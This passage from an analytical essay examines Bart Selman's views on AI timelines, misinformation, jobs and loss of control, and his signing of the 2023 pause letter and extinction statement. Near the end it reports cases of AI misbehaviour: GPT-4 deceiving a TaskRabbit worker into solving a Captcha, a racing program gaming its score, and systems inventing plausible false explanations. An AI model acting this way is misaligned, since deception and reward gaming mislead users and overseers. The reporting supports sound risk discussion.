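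The conjectures that AI settled in 2026 are weaker evidence that human-level AI is near than they look. Selman could imagine machines becoming vastly better than people in some fields, including mathematics, so a system could prove famous theorems and still fall short of AGI as he understood it. The weaknesses that AAAI's panel listed matter more, because a system that can't learn continuously or plan far ahead would fail at many ordinary jobs. That list dates from March 2025, though, and some of it may be out of date.

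For Selman's estimate to be right, some weaknesses of this kind would have to last about another fifteen years. They might not last that long if AI helps develop future systems, which could greatly shorten the remaining work. Griffin reported that a 2025 panel including Selman touched on this possibility.

An estimate of 20 to 25 years now looks too long, though the weaknesses could still last that long, particularly if governments or companies deliberately slow AI development. Selman's remark that the gaps might close in two years or in twenty has held up better. In 2016 he said the field believed human-level AI would arrive between 2026 and 2036. Most of the field didn't believe that then, but this forecast has also held up better than the 20 to 25 year estimate.

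## Misinformation, jobs and loss of human control

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* came out in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called for a six-month halt, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't quickly agree to one. The letter asks whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, and whether people should automate every job, "including the fulfilling ones", build minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation.

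Selman is third on the Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories, after Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and just ahead of Elon Musk. Somebody added false names in the first days, but according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), those at the top of the list are genuine. The institute's staff wrote the letter with advice from experts such as Bengio and Russell, and the other signatories learned of it only when the institute asked them to sign, so Selman had no part in the wording. He was more involved in 2015, when he and Carla Gomes, his colleague on the Sokoban papers, helped write an earlier open letter for the institute (Ju, 2015, *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*).

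A much shorter text followed on 30 May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) noted in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this one. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Selman, Bengio and Russell signed both. Eric Horvitz, Selman's co-chair on the 2008–09 panel, appears beside him on the center's list of AI scientists.

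Selman doesn't seem to have explained either signature in public. The topics listed for his interview on Artificial Intelligence and You that autumn don't include the statements, though he may have discussed them anyway. The closest he comes to giving a reason is in a short, undated note on his Future of Life Institute profile. He wrote that AI's growing abilities are an exciting opportunity, but that "we cannot fully understand the future path of AI", so some research money should go to guarding against existential risks. Someone could accept this argument for funding research without wanting anyone to stop training models.

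Other early signers did explain why they signed. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) sent 143 emails and received contributions from 37 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most didn't share the letter's apocalyptic fears. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", but valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market. Selman isn't among the contributors thanked by name in the paper, though some stayed anonymous, and the people who replied may not be typical. But since Vardi signed despite his disagreements, Selman's signature is weak evidence of whether he wanted the pause itself.

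In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. There is no evidence that Selman signed. The Decoder didn't mention him among the celebrities and researchers who supported the ban, but the institute reports more than 134,000 signatures, so he could have signed without press coverage.

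### Misinformation

Selman's fullest remarks on propaganda, jobs and control all date from May 2021, almost two years before he signed the letter. He was thinking of social networks when he discussed misinformation, since chatbots that could write a convincing news story weren't yet in wide use. He told the Future of Life Institute that the algorithms that choose what people see were "not particularly sophisticated". A network shows a short video to a group of users, then shows it to more people if the group watches it a lot, or to fewer if it doesn't.

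A rule like this can spread falsehoods. Suppose a network shows two videos to 100 people each. One is an accurate report, which 20 people watch to the end, and the other is an alarming made-up story, which 40 people finish. The network then sets each video's next audience at five times the number who finished it. The accurate report gets another 100 viewers each round for as long as its appeal lasts. The made-up story gets 200, then 400, and after ten rounds its audience is over 100,000. This happens without anyone telling the network to favor lies, because the rule doesn't take truth into account.

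Selman called this a problem of value alignment between society and the companies. He doubted that the companies would fix it on their own, because they depend on advertising and a fix would cost them money. If there had been an easy solution, he said, somebody would already have adopted it. He didn't expect a researcher with a better algorithm to solve it either. He also explained why people took so long to notice the problem. People who watch the same news channel can all see its slant, but they don't know what is in one another's feeds.

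The pause letter is about a different danger, machines that write propaganda. Selman briefly mentioned sophisticated deepfakes in 2021, but he has not commented publicly in detail on how LLMs might affect the news.

Critics attacked this part of the letter soon after it appeared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) that producing disinformation was never the hard part, because propagandists also have to get people to see it. The institute answered that it was also concerned about present harms, including bias, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that nobody had to choose between present and future harms. That answer is fair to the institute's other work, but the letter itself gives little space to present harms. The criticism hardly applies to Selman's own remarks,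 which were about distribution from the start.

Some signers did fear machine-written propaganda. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Struckman and Kupiec that propagandists might use AI to manipulate politics. They also cite a study by Georgetown University, OpenAI and Stanford, which found that LLMs could help produce highly persuasive large-scale campaigns. That answers part of the criticism, because a propagandist who can easily write a thousand versions of a story is more likely to have one catch on. But the network's algorithm still determines how many people see each version, so Selman's older worry about distribution applies to machine-written stories too.

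### Jobs and inequality

Selman expected a significant change in the workforce over "the next five, 10, maybe 15 years", or between 2026 and 2036. He didn't regard the loss of work as bad in itself. Machines had already freed people from heavy physical labour, and he hoped AI would do the same for monotonous mental labour, leaving them more time to travel and be creative. But he worried that people would need money to enjoy their free time, and he was "somewhat concerned" about how governments would manage the change.

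He was more worried that the companies with the best AI and the most data could pull far ahead of everyone else, and he described this concentration of benefits as probably the biggest short-term risk of AI. His example was a trading firm whose program reads the news and follows a thousand indicators at once. Any technology can make a few people rich, but he thought AI would do this more because it amplifies whatever its owner can already do. In a darker scenario, 20 or 30 years away, a small group would hold most of the world's resources while everyone else lived reasonably well but within tight limits. He expected voters in almost every country to react strongly before things got that bad.

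Selman had pictured household robots and software for dull tasks, which is quite far from the pause letter's question about automating jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". LLMs became good at writing and programming, which many people enjoy and are well paid for, while household robots are still rare. Selman had noticed this change by his 2023 podcast interview, which covered programming, but his opinion of the change isn't on record.

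Economists usually reply to predictions of mass unemployment that earlier machines destroyed many jobs and people found others. Businesses also take years to reorganise around a new technology, so workers may have time to adjust. This reply is more convincing about the total number of jobs than about who is harmed. A recovery in employment ten years from now does little for a 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer.

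Struckman and Kupiec cite a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could eliminate or diminish 300 million jobs. The estimate combines lost and diminished jobs, so it gives little idea of how many people would be out of work. It is too early to judge Selman's forecast, because the period it covers has only just begun. His larger worry can't be judged by employment alone, since employment could hold steady while most of the profits went to a handful of firms.

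### Loss of control

On control, Selman raised the familiar concern that a system trained on one objective may reach it in ways that violate human values. He said people working on this problem sometimes "gloss over" whose values the system should follow, as if everything would be fine once somebody had put the right ones in. He had expected certain moral truths, such as equality, to be universal, and was surprised by how many people rejected them.

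He also thought his own profession encouraged the wrong habits, because a researcher who gets a good score on a test can publish the result and has little reason to find out what the system learned. He recommended training systems on several objectives, then examining what knowledge they used to achieve them. He feared companies would skip this because AI would become so useful and profitable that nobody would want to "take a step back".

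Perry asked Selman whether existential risk from AI was a legitimate threat. He said people should be aware that it "could develop as a threat" and that there was a risk of runaway systems that nobody properly controlled, but the timescale was unclear to him. He expected more practical problems, such as AI systems that break into computer networks, to come earlier and take up most of people's attention.

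The worst case Selman described for the next fifty to a hundred years involved lethal autonomous weapons, which he said could be as bad as nuclear weapons and "could wipe out humanity". When discussing whether a superintelligence might turn against people, he said, "I think that's manageable." He could therefore have been thinking mainly of weapons when he signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Even so, making the prevention of extinction a global priority is a stronger position than being aware of a possible threat, so he had probably become more worried by 2023, or at least more willing to sound worried.

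Companies have a commercial reason to fix these faults, because nobody wants to buy a system that ignores its instructions. Selman accepted a version of this argument for self-driving cars, which the public won't use unless they are safe. The argument is less convincing when customers can't see the fault because the system gets excellent results by a method nobody has examined. Selman concluded from Sokoban that even the people who built a system could be badly wrong about what it had learned.

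Struckman and Kupiec give the example of a program told to maximise its score in a racing game, which might drive in circles collecting coins and never finish the course. Anyone watching would notice that, but deception is harder to catch. OpenAI documented an early case, according to the Future of Life Institute. People could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring help with odd jobs, into solving a Captcha, the test that websites use to keep programs out. This is close to the practical problems that Selman expected to come first, since a model that can fool a person can get past a computer's defences. It is weak evidence of coming extinction, because somebody had to prompt the model and tricking one worker is a long way from taking over.

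### What he proposed

In 2021, Selman argued that the need for regulation depended on companies' incentives. Makers of self-driving cars want them to be safe, so he thought they could largely regulate themselves. Social networks can profit from fake news, so he thought governments might have to forbid some of what they do. He worried about finance because trading firms keep their systems secret and might be creating risks that nobody outside knows about. He admitted he had no good solution for that.

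He was less impressed by some of policymakers' rules. European discussions of data privacy had included a right to an explanation when an AI system makes a decision about somebody. Selman said this sounds good, but people who have worked with these systems have seen how easily they produce false explanations. If you tell the system not to mention race or gender, it will give another plausible reason. A bank's program could, in effect, turn down an applicant because of her race and cite her postcode. LLMs have made this worse, since they can write a fluent justification for almost anything. Selman's remedy was education, starting fairly early in school, so that voters and politicians would know what AI can and can't do. He also wanted researchers to think about consequences, and said that AAAI had begun asking for an impact statement with papers submitted to its conference.

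He favoured international agreements and thought autonomous weapons were the best place to start. He liked the principle that a human should always take part in a decision to kill, but pointed out that a defensive system may have only a fraction of a second to react, so each system would need its own assessment. He was hopeful that governments would agree, because such weapons could end up in anybody's hands and no country would benefit. That now looks optimistic, since ministers and UN officials were still urging states to begin negotiating a binding treaty in September 2026, more than five years later, according to the Future of Life Institute.

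Selman said that AI was not a zero-sum game between the United States and China, since better and cheaper healthcare would help both countries wherever it was invented. He wanted researchers to share their systems so that more people could look for problems. Perry objected that sharing could speed up AGI and put powerful systems in the wrong hands. Selman agreed that malicious actors might use them, but still thought openness was safer overall and cited synthetic biology as a field where it had helped. Perry then asked why anyone would share an invention that could make all later inventions by itself. Selman replied that science has no end point and that a dominant country would still face other countries' nuclear weapons. His reply doesn't really answer the question, because a country that expects to win everything has little reason to share first.

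Selman's most concrete proposal, which he has repeated since ChatGPT was released, is public computing resources for universities. In the 2024 slides, he suggested that public-private partnerships might provide them, and he wanted research programmes to pay particular attention to ethics, interpretability and "human-compatibility". These resources would help with two of his worries by spreading the benefits of AI beyond a few companies and letting outsiders study models as good as the commercial ones.

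Much of this agrees with the pause letter, which also called for regulators dedicated to AI, public money for safety research and institutions to cope with economic disruption. But the letter treats leaks of powerful models as a danger to track, whereas Selman had wanted more sharing. It also condemns the race to build ever-larger models. Fourteen months after signing it, Selman made the sort of argument that keeps such a race going, telling the National Science Board that other countries would "certainly boost their R&D" with national AI resources.

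### Fear and the pause

In 2021 Selman warned that fear could deprive society of AI's benefits, and complained that it was "so easy to go after the negative aspects". Less than two years later he was listed near the top of the signatories to a letter about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

The two positions are fairly compatible on what the letter requests. The pause would have applied only to training runs for models stronger than GPT-4, which very few companies could attempt. Everyone could have kept using the systems already on the market, and hospitals and universities could have continued their own research. The letter ends with the hope of a long "AI summer" in which people enjoy the rewards. Selman had said in 2021 that society should treat the benefits as its main challenge "and manage the risk while doing so", and a short pause in training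 the most powerful models is one way to manage that risk.

The letter's tone is harder to reconcile, because it was bound to produce frightening headlines and Selman knew how journalists covered AI. He hasn't explained this. GPT-4 may have alarmed him, or he may have felt, as many of the signers in Struckman and Kupiec's survey did, that public attention was worth some exaggeration.

The proposed pause also had practical problems. Critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and the institute suggested limiting the computation used in training, which is measurable but only a rough guide to what a model can do. Others worried that rival countries would catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. No pause took place, and The Decoder concluded in 2025 that the letter had made headlines but had "no impact on the pace of the industry".
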